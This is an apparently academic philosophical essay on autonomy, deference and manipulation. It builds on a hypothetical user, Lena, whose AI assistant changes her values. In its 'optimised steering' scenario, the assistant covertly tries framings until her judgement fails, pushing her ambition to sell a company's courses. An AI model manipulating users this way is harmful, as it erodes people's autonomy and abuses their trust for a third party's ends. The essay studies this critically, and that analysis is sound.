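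Mele's later story about Beth suggests a better way to assess implanted values, which is to use the values that were left untouched. A year after the brainwashing, Beth embraces her new values because they support what she has always valued most, which the brainwashers had left alone. Cyr asks why she could not have done this on the first day. Probably she first needed to experience a life organized around hard philosophical work, an answer he also considers. Lena might similarly ask whether her ambition serves her patients or makes her a better friend, provided that the assistant had not shifted those concerns too. After ten months of talking with it about everything from rotas to dinner, she would find it difficult to know whether it had.

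Christman's "variety of conditions" could include Lena reflecting after a month without the assistant, or in the company of people who knew her before. If her ambition lasts only while the remarks continue, it depends on them. The case for calling it hers is much stronger if it survives a long break and a full account of its history, but it still isn't conclusive, since a thorough enough influence could also outlast the break.

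There is also a practical difficulty. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, concedes that making reflection central to autonomy seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Even self-knowledge would not be enough for Lena, because an adequate description of her history includes facts about how the company trained its assistant, which she can't find by looking inward.

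### The paradox of self-creation

Historical accounts face a sharper version of the ab initio problem about where autonomy begins. If a value is a person's own only when she acquired it through values that were already her own, then her first values can't be hers, and neither can anything she later built on them. Robert Noggle (2005) named this problem in the title of his chapter "Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation".

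Cyr makes a related argument against historical conditions on responsibility. The first time a child is responsible for an action, the character she acts from may be entirely a matter of luck. Beth's implanted character is also a matter of luck, and Cyr sees no relevant difference between the two cases. So if the child can be responsible, Beth can be too.

Mele answers that he requires only that a person lack a certain kind of history, which doesn't oblige anyone to create herself. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence with beliefs, desires and values in place and can shed any of them. Mele doesn't claim that Athena is possible, but if she is, she might own her values from her first moment, because nobody has bypassed her capacities. A child's first values also needn't replace any earlier ones, whereas Beth's new values replaced ones she had worked on for years.

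Mele adds that ordinary children have some control over their values before they are responsible for anything, since they learn from the consequences of what they do. Cyr replies with the case of two children, Tony and Anton, who have the same values and abilities, except that manipulators have just given Anton his. Neither is responsible for having his values, so Cyr thinks that if one is responsible for acting on them, the other is too. It is hard to say whose position is stronger on responsibility, but Mele's seems stronger on autonomy, because the complaint about Beth is that someone overrode a person who was already governing herself, and a small child has only begun to govern itself.

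Still, a condition about overriding existing values can't explain every failure of autonomy. The pupil whose education left her unable to question her attitudes may have had no earlier values for her teachers to override. If she doesn't govern herself, that is partly because she can't revise her values now. This suggests that a good history is not enough for autonomy without present control.

Cyr's own view, which he calls history-sensitive structuralism, is that a person's present psychology is enough to make her responsible, but the more her character is a matter of luck for her, the less responsible she is. She can reduce the luck over time by reflecting on her values and reshaping them, which Cyr, borrowing a term from Joel Feinberg, calls "self-re-creation". If the same holds for autonomy, Beth's devotion is slightly her own on the first day and could become more so. That is more believable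 than the idea that it becomes hers all at once a year later. But the reflection has to be her own work, so Lena would gain little by reflecting on her ambition every evening with an assistant that was still selling courses.

### From brainwashing to ordinary manipulation

Even if the verdict on Beth is right, it doesn't automatically carry over to Lena. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes the "global" manipulation discussed in the free will literature from ordinary manipulation. Global manipulation reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, usually by extraordinary means such as brain engineering or radical indoctrination. Ordinary manipulation includes guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure. Few philosophers have explored the connection between the two, and the entry names only Long (2014) and Todd (2013) as exceptions. It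 leaves open whether ordinary manipulation partly takes away what global manipulation takes away completely.

Mele describes a man, Carl, who has resolved not to eat snacks for six months. Carl usually feels a couple of moderate urges to snack each day and gives in on about one day in ten. Just for fun, someone flashes a subliminal message that gives him one more moderate urge, and he eats a snack. Mele thinks it plausible that Carl is responsible for eating it, provided that he is responsible when he gives in to the same sort of urge on other days.

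Cyr worries that Mele now needs a point at which full responsibility abruptly turns into none. That point would have to fall somewhere in a series of possible cases between Carl and Beth in which the influence gets steadily more likely to succeed. On Cyr's own view, responsibility declines gradually, and he allows that Mele might develop his view that way too.

On any single evening, Lena's case resembles Carl's. A remark gives her a pang of envy that she could resist, and sometimes she gives in. But Carl's resolution is presumably intact the next day, while each extra shift Lena works might slightly weaken her attachment to the choir, leaving her less able to resist the next pang. Over many evenings, this could add up to a change that no single evening could cause. The change would still be smaller than Beth's, because Lena keeps most of her other values and can use them to resist. Historical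 accounts therefore support a weaker claim about ordinary manipulation than about brainwashing, namely that it can make one value less a person's own while leaving her broadly autonomous.

### The four histories

In "argument", Lena's ambition counts as her own under both conditions. The assistant gave her reasons on both sides, and she used her capacities to weigh them. If she later learned exactly how the conversations went, she would find little to reject in them. She might regret the result, but that would be an ordinary change of mind.

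The two accounts can give different verdicts on "Optimised steering". On the extended idea of bypassing, Lena's ambition is not fully her own, because the assistant kept trying framings until it found those that her judgement failed to stop. The case for this verdict is stronger if she can no longer shed the ambition. On Christman's account, the verdict depends on how she would react to learning how she came to have it. Many people would be appalled to learn that their priorities had changed because of a sales target. If Lena were pleased, however, the ambition would count as her own, unless something had distorted her reflection. This is a weakness in the account, since two users with identical histories could get opposite verdicts because one of them was easier to reconcile to what had happened.

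Natalie's storm shows that an "unaimed lean" isn't harmless just because nobody intended it. But unlike the steering, the lean pushes Lena in one direction without any search for what works on her, so her judgement has a better chance of stopping it, especially if she knows about it. Whether it bypasses her capacities depends on how far she can correct for it. Christman's test may be too lenient here, because people tend to resent a scheme more than an accident, and Lena might accept an unintended lean that had moved her just as far as the company's steering would have.

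In "Request", Lena consents, and Mele's later condition covers only manipulation to which the person did not consent. She made her request early, when the assistant had had little chance to produce the wish behind it. If that wish was her own, she used the assistant as someone might use a strict coach, and her ambition need not be foreign to her just because the coaching worked partly through envy. The 1991 and 2009 versions of Christman's condition can give different results here. If Lena would have resisted the nightly remarks had she paid attention to them, her ambition may fail the 1991 version. It can still pass the 2009 version, just as Christman can love playing the piano and hate how he learned.

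So her request can make the result hers, but only as far as the request went. Lena asked to be more ambitious. If she meant she wanted to stop talking herself out of applying for posts, she did not ask to care less about her family. An assistant that went on until promotion came first would have exceeded her request, and she would need to endorse that further change on some other ground. Her consent also covers only methods she understood or would have accepted, and she can withdraw it. If she told the assistant in the sixth month that she was now ambitious enough and it carried on, the later change would have the same history as "optimised steering", even if she had once asked for every remark.

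## Judging for oneself while relying on an adviser

A person can hold a value that is fully her own and still govern herself badly because she no longer notices when following it is a mistake. This is a failure of competence, and an adviser who is always available could cause it without changing any of her values.

### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a detailed account of how decisions respond to reasons in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They call the process that produces an action its "mechanism". Ordinary deliberation is one mechanism, and acting under hypnosis is another. To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we imagine the same mechanism operating when the person has a strong reason to do something else. Receptivity is the ability to recognise such a reason, and reactivity is the ability to act on it. An addict who knows exactly how his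 habit harms him and can't stop is receptive but barely reactive.

Fischer and Ravizza set a stricter requirement for receptivity, or recognising reasons, than for reactivity, or acting on them. The reasons a person would recognise must form an intelligible pattern with some basis in reality. A nurse who would see a headache as a reason to turn down a shift, but would not see a broken leg as one, lacks that pattern. Reactivity requires only that the same mechanism would lead a person to act differently in at least one possible situation where she had sufficient reason to.

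Mele objected by describing an agoraphobic man who misses his daughter's wedding next door. The man sees every reason to go, but only a fire would get him out of the house. Since he would react to the fire, he meets the weak requirement, yet it seems harsh to hold him responsible for staying at home. The requirement looks even less adequate for autonomy, because someone who can leave home only in a fire isn't governing himself when he stays in.

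Receptivity matters at least as much for control over one's values, because people can't revise a value in light of reasons they don't see. Suppose a man who has always valued thrift used to notice when it was making him stingy, because a friend went quiet as he split the bill to the penny. Then he starts reviewing each week with a budgeting assistant that tracks only his spending, and by that measure most weeks go well. Two years later he values thrift exactly as much as before, and nobody has talked him into anything. The value is still his own, but he has stopped looking at his friends' faces when the bill comes, so he can no longer tell when his thrift has gone too far.

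When someone decides with an assistant's help, it isn't obvious whether the mechanism is her own deliberation, which may be as responsive to reasons as ever, or her deliberation combined with the assistant's replies, which responds only to reasons that one of them brings up. The second description better fits a settled habit of relying on the assistant, because Fischer and Ravizza test the process that actually operates. So a person's way of deciding can become less responsive while her abilities, tested alone, stay the same, and she could then recover just by using them again.

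### The deferential wife

In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill tries to explain what is wrong with servility when the servile person gives up only her own interests, so that others seem to have no right to complain. His best-known example is a deferential wife. She dresses to her husband's taste, hosts the guests he chooses, and willingly moves to another city for his career, giving little weight to her own friendships. She rarely forms values of her own, and when she does, she treats them as less important than his. Hill argues that her fault is failing to understand or properly value her own moral rights.

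Philosophers of autonomy have used the example of a wife who defers to her husband to ask whether such a person governs herself. She might pass any structural test, which looks only at how her attitudes fit together, since she may be wholeheartedly content to be moved by his wishes. If asked why she defers, she might sincerely reply that this is who she is.

Andrea Westlund holds that autonomy requires a certain attitude to criticism. Westlund's dissertation, *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), describes responsibility for self as a disposition to hold oneself answerable to others. *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis* (Jackson 2018) quotes a later formulation, that one must be answerable "to external critical perspectives". Suppose a friend asks the deferential wife why she moved, and she says that her husband wanted to. The friend asks why his wishes should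 settle the matter, and she reports what her husband thinks about that too. On Westlund's view, she lacks autonomy because she never treats the question as one she has to answer for herself.

Another woman might live the same way but be ready to defend her deference, perhaps on religious grounds. Westlund's condition allows that she is autonomous. It doesn't require her reasons to be good, rule out any way of life, or depend on finding a hidden self that her deference expresses. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund writes that the language of owning one's motives appeals to her mainly because it suggests being answerable for them.

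Answerability is a useful test for Lena because other people can apply it. Suppose Marta, a friend from the choir, asks Lena why she has missed three rehearsals. Lena might say that she could run the department better than its current head and wants the chance. Or she might say that she and the assistant worked out that this was best. The second reply is harmless if she can explain why it was best when Marta asks. If she can only offer to look up the conversation, she resembles the deferential wife.

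An assistant makes this test easier to pass, however, because it can give Lena a polished defence of her ambition, including replies to the objections Marta is most likely to raise. Reciting that defence wouldn't satisfy Westlund's condition, which concerns Lena's disposition to answer for herself. But Marta might need to ask several unexpected questions to tell whether Lena is reciting, and few friends question each other that closely.

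### Trusting one's own judgement

Paul Benson's "Free Agency and Self-Worth" (1994) adapts an example from the film *Gaslight*, in which a husband makes his wife believe that she is losing her mind. In Benson's version, the husband is a doctor who sincerely believes, in line with the medicine of his day, that his excitable wife is ill. She trusts his diagnosis for reasons that seem good to her. Her values and her ability to reason are intact, but she no longer thinks she is fit to answer for what she does. Benson concludes that free agency requires some sense of being worthy to answer for one's own conduct.

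This adds to Westlund's condition, because a person who thinks her answers are worthless won't be disposed to give them. The husband in Benson's example isn't trying to control his wife, so, as with Natalie's storm, the loss can happen without anyone intending it.

An adviser that is usually right can discourage a person from relying on her own judgment. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* criticises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposed "Choice Engine", a system that corrects for a person's biases and steers her towards what she would want. She could still choose any option, but the essay argues that the system would be right so often that overriding it would start to feel like pride.

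Lena may be right to trust her assistant. People often have good evidence that others judge better than they do, and refusing to defer would then be stubborn. The problem arises when trust spreads from one subject to another. If the assistant has been right about two hundred rotas and recipes, Lena has good reason to trust it on those subjects. That record is little evidence that it can judge how much her choir should matter to her, but she may remember it as an assistant that is usually right.

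### A doctor's facts and an adviser's ranking

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a knee operation has an 80 per cent chance of ending her pain and that recovery takes six months. She can't check either figure, but she can still decide autonomously, because she uses her own standards to judge whether the operation is worth six months of recovery. If she later learns that the figures were wrong, she can use the same standards to judge what she lost because of the mistake.

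Relying on someone's ranking of what matters is different, because the ranking supplies the standards for judging advice. If an adviser tells the patient that freedom from pain matters more than a summer with her children, and she accepts this only because the adviser said so, she has fewer standards of her own for judging the advice. If she lets the adviser set her whole ranking, she can judge whether doing so served her well only by the adviser's standards.

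In practice, advice often mixes predictions with judgments about what matters. "You should have the operation" does both, and a good friend's opinion about what matters can be worth having. But treating such an opinion as a reason to think again is different from treating it as settling the question. A patient who is told that she'd regret missing the summer, and recognises that this is true, has come to see it for herself.

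Joseph Raz's theory of authority, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), helps explain why deference is sometimes reasonable. Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate if a person who follows it acts better on the reasons that already apply to her than she would by following her own judgement. He adds that some decisions are more important to make for oneself than to get right. Someone who lets a sommelier choose her wine loses very little, but if she let an adviser decide whether she should have children, the choice would not really be her own, even if it turned out well.

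A person can autonomously choose to let an adviser decide for her what is valuable, but the life that follows may be less autonomous. In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett (2023) argues that certain kinds of deference undermine autonomy because they are a form of rule by another person, not because the deferrer betrays an authentic self or overlooks objective reasons. On this view, she loses only part of the good of writing her own life.

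This explains the deferential wife well, but it is harder to apply to an AI adviser. In "optimised steering", a company stands behind the advice and could count as ruling, but it is hard to say who rules in "unaimed lean", since nobody intended the slant. *The Abnegated Self* considers a broader range of cases, where people seem to transfer their agency to another person, to external pressures or even to an idea. If such transfers are possible, a person can stop ruling herself without anyone else taking over.

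In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025) proposes AI advisers that help people live better by their own standards. He argues that nobody can coherently use personalisation to submit to a dictatorial adviser that disregards her perspective, and he compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery. The argument works for personalised advisers, since an adviser that ignored the user's perspective wouldn't be personalised. It doesn't rule out submitting to another kind of adviser, such as one that follows a fixed religious or moral creed. A person could do that autonomously, though she would govern herself less afterwards.

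Refusing all help is a poor alternative to relying on an adviser. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, describes a dilemma in which people either lose agency because complex decisions overwhelm them or lose autonomy because someone else controls how their choices are arranged. A person with too many decisions to make may delegate the less important ones so that she can make the important ones herself. This seems compatible with autonomy as long as she keeps enough of her own standards to judge the results and can take those decisions back.

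### Missing warnings and lost practice

To take a decision back from an adviser, a person must be able to notice when the advice has gone wrong and still be able to decide without it. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI advice can weaken both abilities.

AI systems often give no sign that they have failed, whereas other tools usually do. Damage to a shovel is visible, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient has failed to hold their breath during a scan. But an image classifier that mistakes a yellow object for a banana presents that answer just as it would a correct one. Its stated confidence may not help, because slight changes to an image can lead it to give badly wrong answers with high confidence. Users then have only a general impression of how reliable the system is, so they tend to rely on it too much or too little.

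Buijsman and colleagues describe this as a problem of metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Doubt normally prompts a person to slow down and check. If advice is fluent whether or not it is sound, she may never feel that doubt.

The problem is probably worse for values. A biopsy can show that a diagnosis was wrong, but no test will show Lena that she has ranked promotion too high. Regret is the closest thing she has to a warning sign, but the same influence can also change what she regrets.

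The slower harm is loss of skill. Many of the findings Buijsman and colleagues collect come from older decision-support systems. Auditors who mostly worked with audit software, for example, were less able to perform audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. Doctors who had relied on AI systems became less confident in their own diagnoses, which Buijsman and colleagues call metacognitive deskilling. The two effects can reinforce each other, because people who know less have more reason to defer, and deferring gives them less practice.

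Recent studies have measured what happens when people lose access to the AI. The 6 per cent fall in tumour detection cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish endoscopy centres. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The rate therefore fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. The study was observational, so changes in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

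Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about cause, though mainly for people still learning a skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students in mathematics. Students who practised with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. Compared with students who had no AI, they did 127 per cent better on the practice problems and about as well on the exam.

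In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz they took without it, while those who had coded by hand averaged 67 per cent. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant for explanations generally did better than people who delegated the coding to it.

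These experiments suggest that the damage depends heavily on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. But they tested mathematics and programming, not the weighing of values, and none lasted as long as Lena's ten months. Leuenberger, in *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, suggests that someone who constantly uses AI to find the music, career or political candidate she likes might forget how to do it herself. This is plausible given the evidence, but the effect may well be smaller, because a person keeps weighing what matters whenever a friend needs help or two invitations clash, whereas a doctor may use AI for nearly every colonoscopy. The risk is greatest for questions that a person now considers only with the assistant.

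### Independence from other people's power

A person may keep all her skills and still live under someone else's control. Relational theorists agree that people are essentially social and that this is compatible with autonomy (Lee, 2023, *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*). Relationships can support autonomy as well as obstruct it. On weaker versions of the view, they matter because they help or harm a person's ability to reflect. On stronger versions, certain relationships are part of what autonomy is, so a person in the wrong relationships lacks autonomy however well she reflects.

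Marina Oshana's "Personal Autonomy and Society" (1998) defends a strong version of the view that autonomy depends on a person's situation as much as on her state of mind. Oshana argues that an autonomous person must have real authority over the choices that shape her life and an adequate range of options. She must also be able to pursue values that differ from those of people with influence over her, without risking reprisals. Someone who freely became a slave and is content with his life would not be autonomous, because his owner decides how he lives.

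The book chapter *Answerability* defends strong accounts of autonomy against Westlund's alternative. Oppressive circumstances seem to undermine autonomy, but calling people non-autonomous because of their circumstances seems to erase their agency. The chapter responds to this dilemma by separating autonomy from moral responsibility and from having an authentic perspective of one's own. It argues that being answerable may be enough for responsibility, but not for autonomy. On this view, a woman's commitments can be her own, and she can be responsible for acting on them, even though she lacks autonomy because someone else controls her life.

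Republican political philosophers make a similar point about freedom. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination. Critics often object that a power its holder will almost certainly never use hardly limits anyone. Pettit replies that the slave can do as he wishes only because his master is willing to let him, and a low probability of interference doesn't change that.

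Even if a company's unused power over a person reduces her freedom, it may not reduce her autonomy, since she can still examine and revise her values perfectly well. It seems more accurate to say that the power makes her autonomy insecure. This insecurity is especially serious for values, because she may approve of a change to them once it has happened. She can't count on objecting afterwards, so she needs protection beforehand.

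In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Frank Lovett judges how serious such power is by how hard it would be for a person to leave the relationship, how unequal the power within it is, and whether rules constrain how the stronger party uses it. Lena can close her account at any time, so she is far less dominated than a slave. But leaving becomes harder as she comes to rely on the assistant for help with rotas, meals and difficult colleagues. The company could also change the assistant's behaviour overnight without telling her. Her family influences her too, but she knows them and can argue with them.

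### Queloz and Lang on personalised advisers

Matthieu Queloz and Lang disagree about whether good design could solve this problem. Lang's proposed adviser would build two models of its user, one of her as she is and one of the person she aspires to be, and give advice that narrows the gap between the two. If she and the adviser disagreed about what she values, they would "co-reason", each giving reasons and asking for them. Lang introduces co-reasoning mainly to address what he calls the anchoring problem, the question of when an adviser should accept that its user's values have changed.

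Lang also recognises an "interference problem". A user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false claim about her values, and by accepting it she may make it true. He thinks the risk is greatest for people who consult the adviser constantly, and for those who are impressionable or isolated. In his view, giving the adviser a cautious default style and letting the user choose how it interacts with her can reduce this risk.

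Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, objects that this neglects unequal power. He starts from the political theorist Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", the view that a liberal society should put preventing the worst evils ahead of pursuing the greatest goods. He worries that powerful people could use personalised advisers to manipulate their users. He also argues that reasoning together doesn't make the user and the adviser equal. For example, in a dispute about what the user really values, the adviser can cite 132 earlier occasions on which she felt differently, and she may find this hard to resist because she remembers far less.

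In reply, Lang (2025) argues in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that third parties could not interfere with an adviser built to his design. Once paired with its user, the adviser would take in only what she told it or the data she gave it, through a single "intake valve". The remaining outside influence would come from basic commitments that any such adviser needs, for example about logic, evidence and how values change. Lang suggests that developers may need to disclose some of these.

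This reply doesn't remove the worry about domination. The valve limits what enters the adviser once someone starts using it, but Lang's adviser starts as an ordinary language model, so its training could already have slanted it. A company could also advertise a valve it hadn't built. Lang accepts that it would be hard to verify whether a supposedly personalised adviser was secretly serving someone else's values, but he treats this as a separate issue. For a republican it is the main issue, because the company's power over the user depends on what the company could do without being stopped.

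Lang's answer to the point about memory is stronger. He argues that overwhelming evidence should be hard to resist, whoever presents it. If thirty of a user's closest friends and relatives agreed that her present view was out of character, or if her own journal showed the same thing, she ought to take that evidence seriously.

But the comparison holds only under certain conditions. Thirty friends know different sides of her life and can disagree with each other, while the adviser is a single source with only the information that reaches it. The adviser may also show her only the occasions it selects, whereas she can read her whole journal. The evidence also means less if the adviser helped to produce it. Suppose Lena says in the eighth month that she misses the choir, and the assistant replies that she has chosen the extra shift on forty recent occasions. In "optimised steering", those forty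 choices are partly evidence of how well the steering has worked.

Even a fair and complete record shows what the user has valued, which may differ from what she should value next. Lang quotes Queloz's earlier objection that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang agrees that the user has to make the decision and argues that co-reasoning leaves it to her. That seems right, provided the user doesn't mistake the model's prediction for her own decision.

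Queloz and Lang also disagree about politics. Queloz argues that personalised advice can stabilise domination by turning injustices into private problems of self-improvement. If Lena's hospital is short of pharmacists, for example, an assistant might help her cope with extra shifts even though she and her colleagues have good reason to demand more staff. Lang replies that whether a user sees her problems as political depends on her own values. This reply is convincing for a user who already sees them that way, but less so for one who has never considered that they might be political.

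Queloz proposes three constraints: preventing domination should come first, the public should be able to contest the norms on which advisers operate, and some civic burdens shouldn't be open to personalisation. Lang accepts the first and supports the second, with reservations about how much democratic control it would involve. He objects to building the third into an adviser, because an adviser that pushed civic beliefs on its user would no longer be personalised. They end up agreeing on more than their starting points suggest, and Lang's acceptance of the first constraint makes verification harder to set aside.

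### Lena's judgement in the four versions

Suppose Lena's choir is about to fold because it has too few altos. A useful test of her judgement is whether she would treat this as a reason to turn down an extra shift. If she would when Marta phones, but the choir never comes up when Lena plans her week with the assistant, she can still judge for herself but makes little use of that ability in her usual way of deciding.

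In "argument", the assistant would raise the choir's trouble and she would weigh it. Even so, ten months of excellent help could leave her worse at thinking of considerations herself, because the assistant has always listed them. The Turkish experiment is some evidence that the form of help matters. An assistant that first asked what she might miss about rehearsals would leave more of the work to her than one that gave her a complete list.

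In "optimised steering", nothing prompts the assistant to mention the choir unless doing so helps sell courses. Lena may never have decided to defer and may think she reached each decision herself, so she is less likely to notice the problem than the deferential wife, who knows whose wishes she follows. In "unaimed lean", the assistant might mention the choir but present it as a scheduling difficulty. Lena would then recognise the reason but give it too little weight. This is also a failure of receptivity, and it is harder to detect than simple ignorance.

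The same company could run the assistant in all four versions and could change it at any time, so power alone doesn't distinguish them, and Lena's autonomy is insecure even in "argument". The company uses that power only in "optimised steering", but it also has it in the other versions unless something prevents it from changing the assistant.

In "request", Lena knowingly handed the assistant part of the work of changing her values. Her autonomy depends on whether she can still judge the result by standards she didn't hand over. She might ask whether she has become bold enough to apply for the post while still being someone her family can rely on. If she can answer that herself, and the assistant would stop when she told it to, she still controls the change she asked for. If she has to ask the assistant whether she is ambitious enough yet, she has handed over more than she meant to.

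## What makes an influence manipulative

In "optimised steering", the company behind Lena's assistant uses its power over her to sell courses. Most people would call this manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

Philosophers roughly agree that manipulation is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative, as when a robber demands her money or her life. Rational persuasion gives her reasons and lets her weigh them. But plenty of innocent influence is also neither. Someone who wears a suit to a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes can't justify, and hardly anyone minds. A definition therefore has to identify what is faulty about manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject treats this as a separate question from why manipulation is wrong. For example, an interrogator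 who manipulates a terrorist by playing on her emotions to find a hidden bomb is probably right to do so.

### Bypassing or undermining reason

The dean's brainwashers changed Beth's values without engaging her reason at all, and many philosophers have treated something like this as the defining feature of manipulation. But if manipulation had to bypass reason completely, almost nothing that people call manipulation would qualify, since flattery, exaggeration and guilt trips all give a person something to think about.

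A broader definition also includes influence that undermines reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses such a definition, under which a manipulator deliberately bypasses or degrades someone's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, considers several meanings of "undermining" reason. It could mean making a person unable to reason properly, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. But a doctor can get a patient to refuse a treatment just by exploiting a bias she already has, telling her that 10 per cent of patients die rather than that 90 per cent survive. So perhaps undermining reason means stopping it from serving a person's ends, since this patient wants any treatment that might help her. Even that is too narrow,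 because a manipulator can also exploit a false belief from which the victim reasons faultlessly. The broadest definition therefore requires the influence to stop a person from acting on the reasons that actually apply to her.

Gorin's counterexample to this version is a politician, Green, who cares only about global warming. She can't win on that issue, so she adopts the most popular policies, whatever she thinks of them, and argues for them well. Once elected, she pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. She seems to have manipulated her voters, even if the popular policies were the right ones and were the reason people voted for her.

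A defender could answer that Green misled her voters about what she would do in office, and so did undermine their reasoning. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* avoids this complication with a version in which a politician wins by giving voters good arguments for protecting the environment, though she doesn't care about it herself. It is less obvious that she manipulates anyone, since the voters may get what they voted for. Still, Gorin is right that someone who cares only about whether a reason works will use good reasons whenever they work best.

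### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. They count an influence as covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. The best example of covert influence is probably Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who plants a handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful, a plan that would fail if Othello knew about it.

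Work on AI often defines manipulation similarly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI dialogues, adds that the user has not consented to the system's objective and has no reason to suspect it.

Nagging and guilt trips are the standard counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who asks for a new phone at every meal hides neither the influence nor its purpose. When a mother sighs that she will be spending Christmas alone, her son may know exactly what she is doing and still feel guilty enough to book a train ticket. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, mention the reply that such tactics are really coercion, but this stretches the word, because the son has acceptable alternatives.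 Jongepier and Klenk also point out that people complain about advertising they can see is manipulative, which would make no sense if manipulation were hidden by definition.

The definition would also make manipulation too easy to eliminate. Suppose Lena's assistant began every conversation with a notice that the company had trained it to sell courses. The remarks about younger colleagues might work just as well, because Lena could know about the sales target without knowing which remarks serve it.

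### Trickery

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Noggle applies these standards as the manipulator understands them. Under this account, Iago's treatment of Othello is manipulative because Iago thinks Othello's jealousy is baseless, but someone who spreads panic about a danger he sincerely believes in is not manipulating anyone. Many guilt trips also count as manipulation, since the person behind them often knows that the guilt is out of proportion.

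Open threats are harder to explain if manipulation means trying to make someone get something wrong. Klenk describes a terrible cook, Mark, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats what he has made. Her belief that he might do it could be true and her fear entirely appropriate, and Mark needn't want her to be mistaken about anything.

In 2025 Noggle revised the definition to cover such cases. Under the new definition, manipulation works by causing a mistake, and giving in to pressure counts as the mistake of acting against one's better judgement. This fits the parent who buys the phone just to end the nagging, but it doesn't obviously fit Carola, who may reasonably judge that eating a bad lunch is the best thing to do.

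### Pressure

In their 1986 work on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. She could refuse, though it would be awkward. On this view, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, which easily explains the cases of Mark and the teenager.

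The view that manipulation is a form of pressure doesn't explain Iago, who manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore claim only that some manipulation works through pressure. Even that claim needs a restriction, because a friend who says she'll be hurt if you miss her wedding also puts pressure on you. She isn't manipulating you, since what she says is true and relevant.

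One could define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow (1978) similarly defined it as deceiving a person or playing on a supposed weakness. Such an either-or definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks no strict definition is possible. On his view, cases of manipulation resemble one another in various ways, and the image of operating a person like a machine connects them.

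### Carelessness about reasons

On Klenk's simpler account, the manipulator in each case doesn't care whether the influence reveals reasons. An influence reveals reasons if it helps a person recognise her reasons and therefore do what they support. An argument can do this, but so can a picture or a display of emotion. The test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. A persuader would have, but Iago, Mark and Green would not, because they chose their methods for their effect.

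Klenk adds a condition that the chosen method must actually reveal reasons. Read literally, this makes a conscientious teacher manipulative if their explanation only confuses the class, so the definition seems better without it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk also changes the name of his view from "carelessness" to "indifference", because the old word suggested laziness and manipulators can plan very carefully.

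The strongest objection is that the definition is too broad. Under it, a job applicant who wears a suit because it works is manipulating the interviewers. Klenk accepts that lovers and parents often manipulate harmlessly, and holds that manipulation is wrong only where the situation calls for persuasion. That is consistent, but it makes calling something manipulative much less of a criticism than it usually is.

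The definition also has an odd result for honest advertising. Suppose two companies put up identical, accurate posters about a medicine, but one would have lied if lying had sold more. On Klenk's test, only the company willing to lie manipulates its readers, though both posters affect them in the same way.

### Whose intention?

Marcia Baron imagines someone apologising for having manipulated a friend without meaning to or realising it. The apology sounds strange, which suggests that manipulation requires an intention. But Baron thinks it's enough to want one's way and be reckless about how one gets it, even without intending to lead anyone astray. A person may do this without being aware of it. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty. Joan's behaviour seems manipulative, even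 though she doesn't consciously intend to cause guilt.

These are still people, whereas an AI assistant may have no intentions at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps those that increase purchases. It could end up with designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

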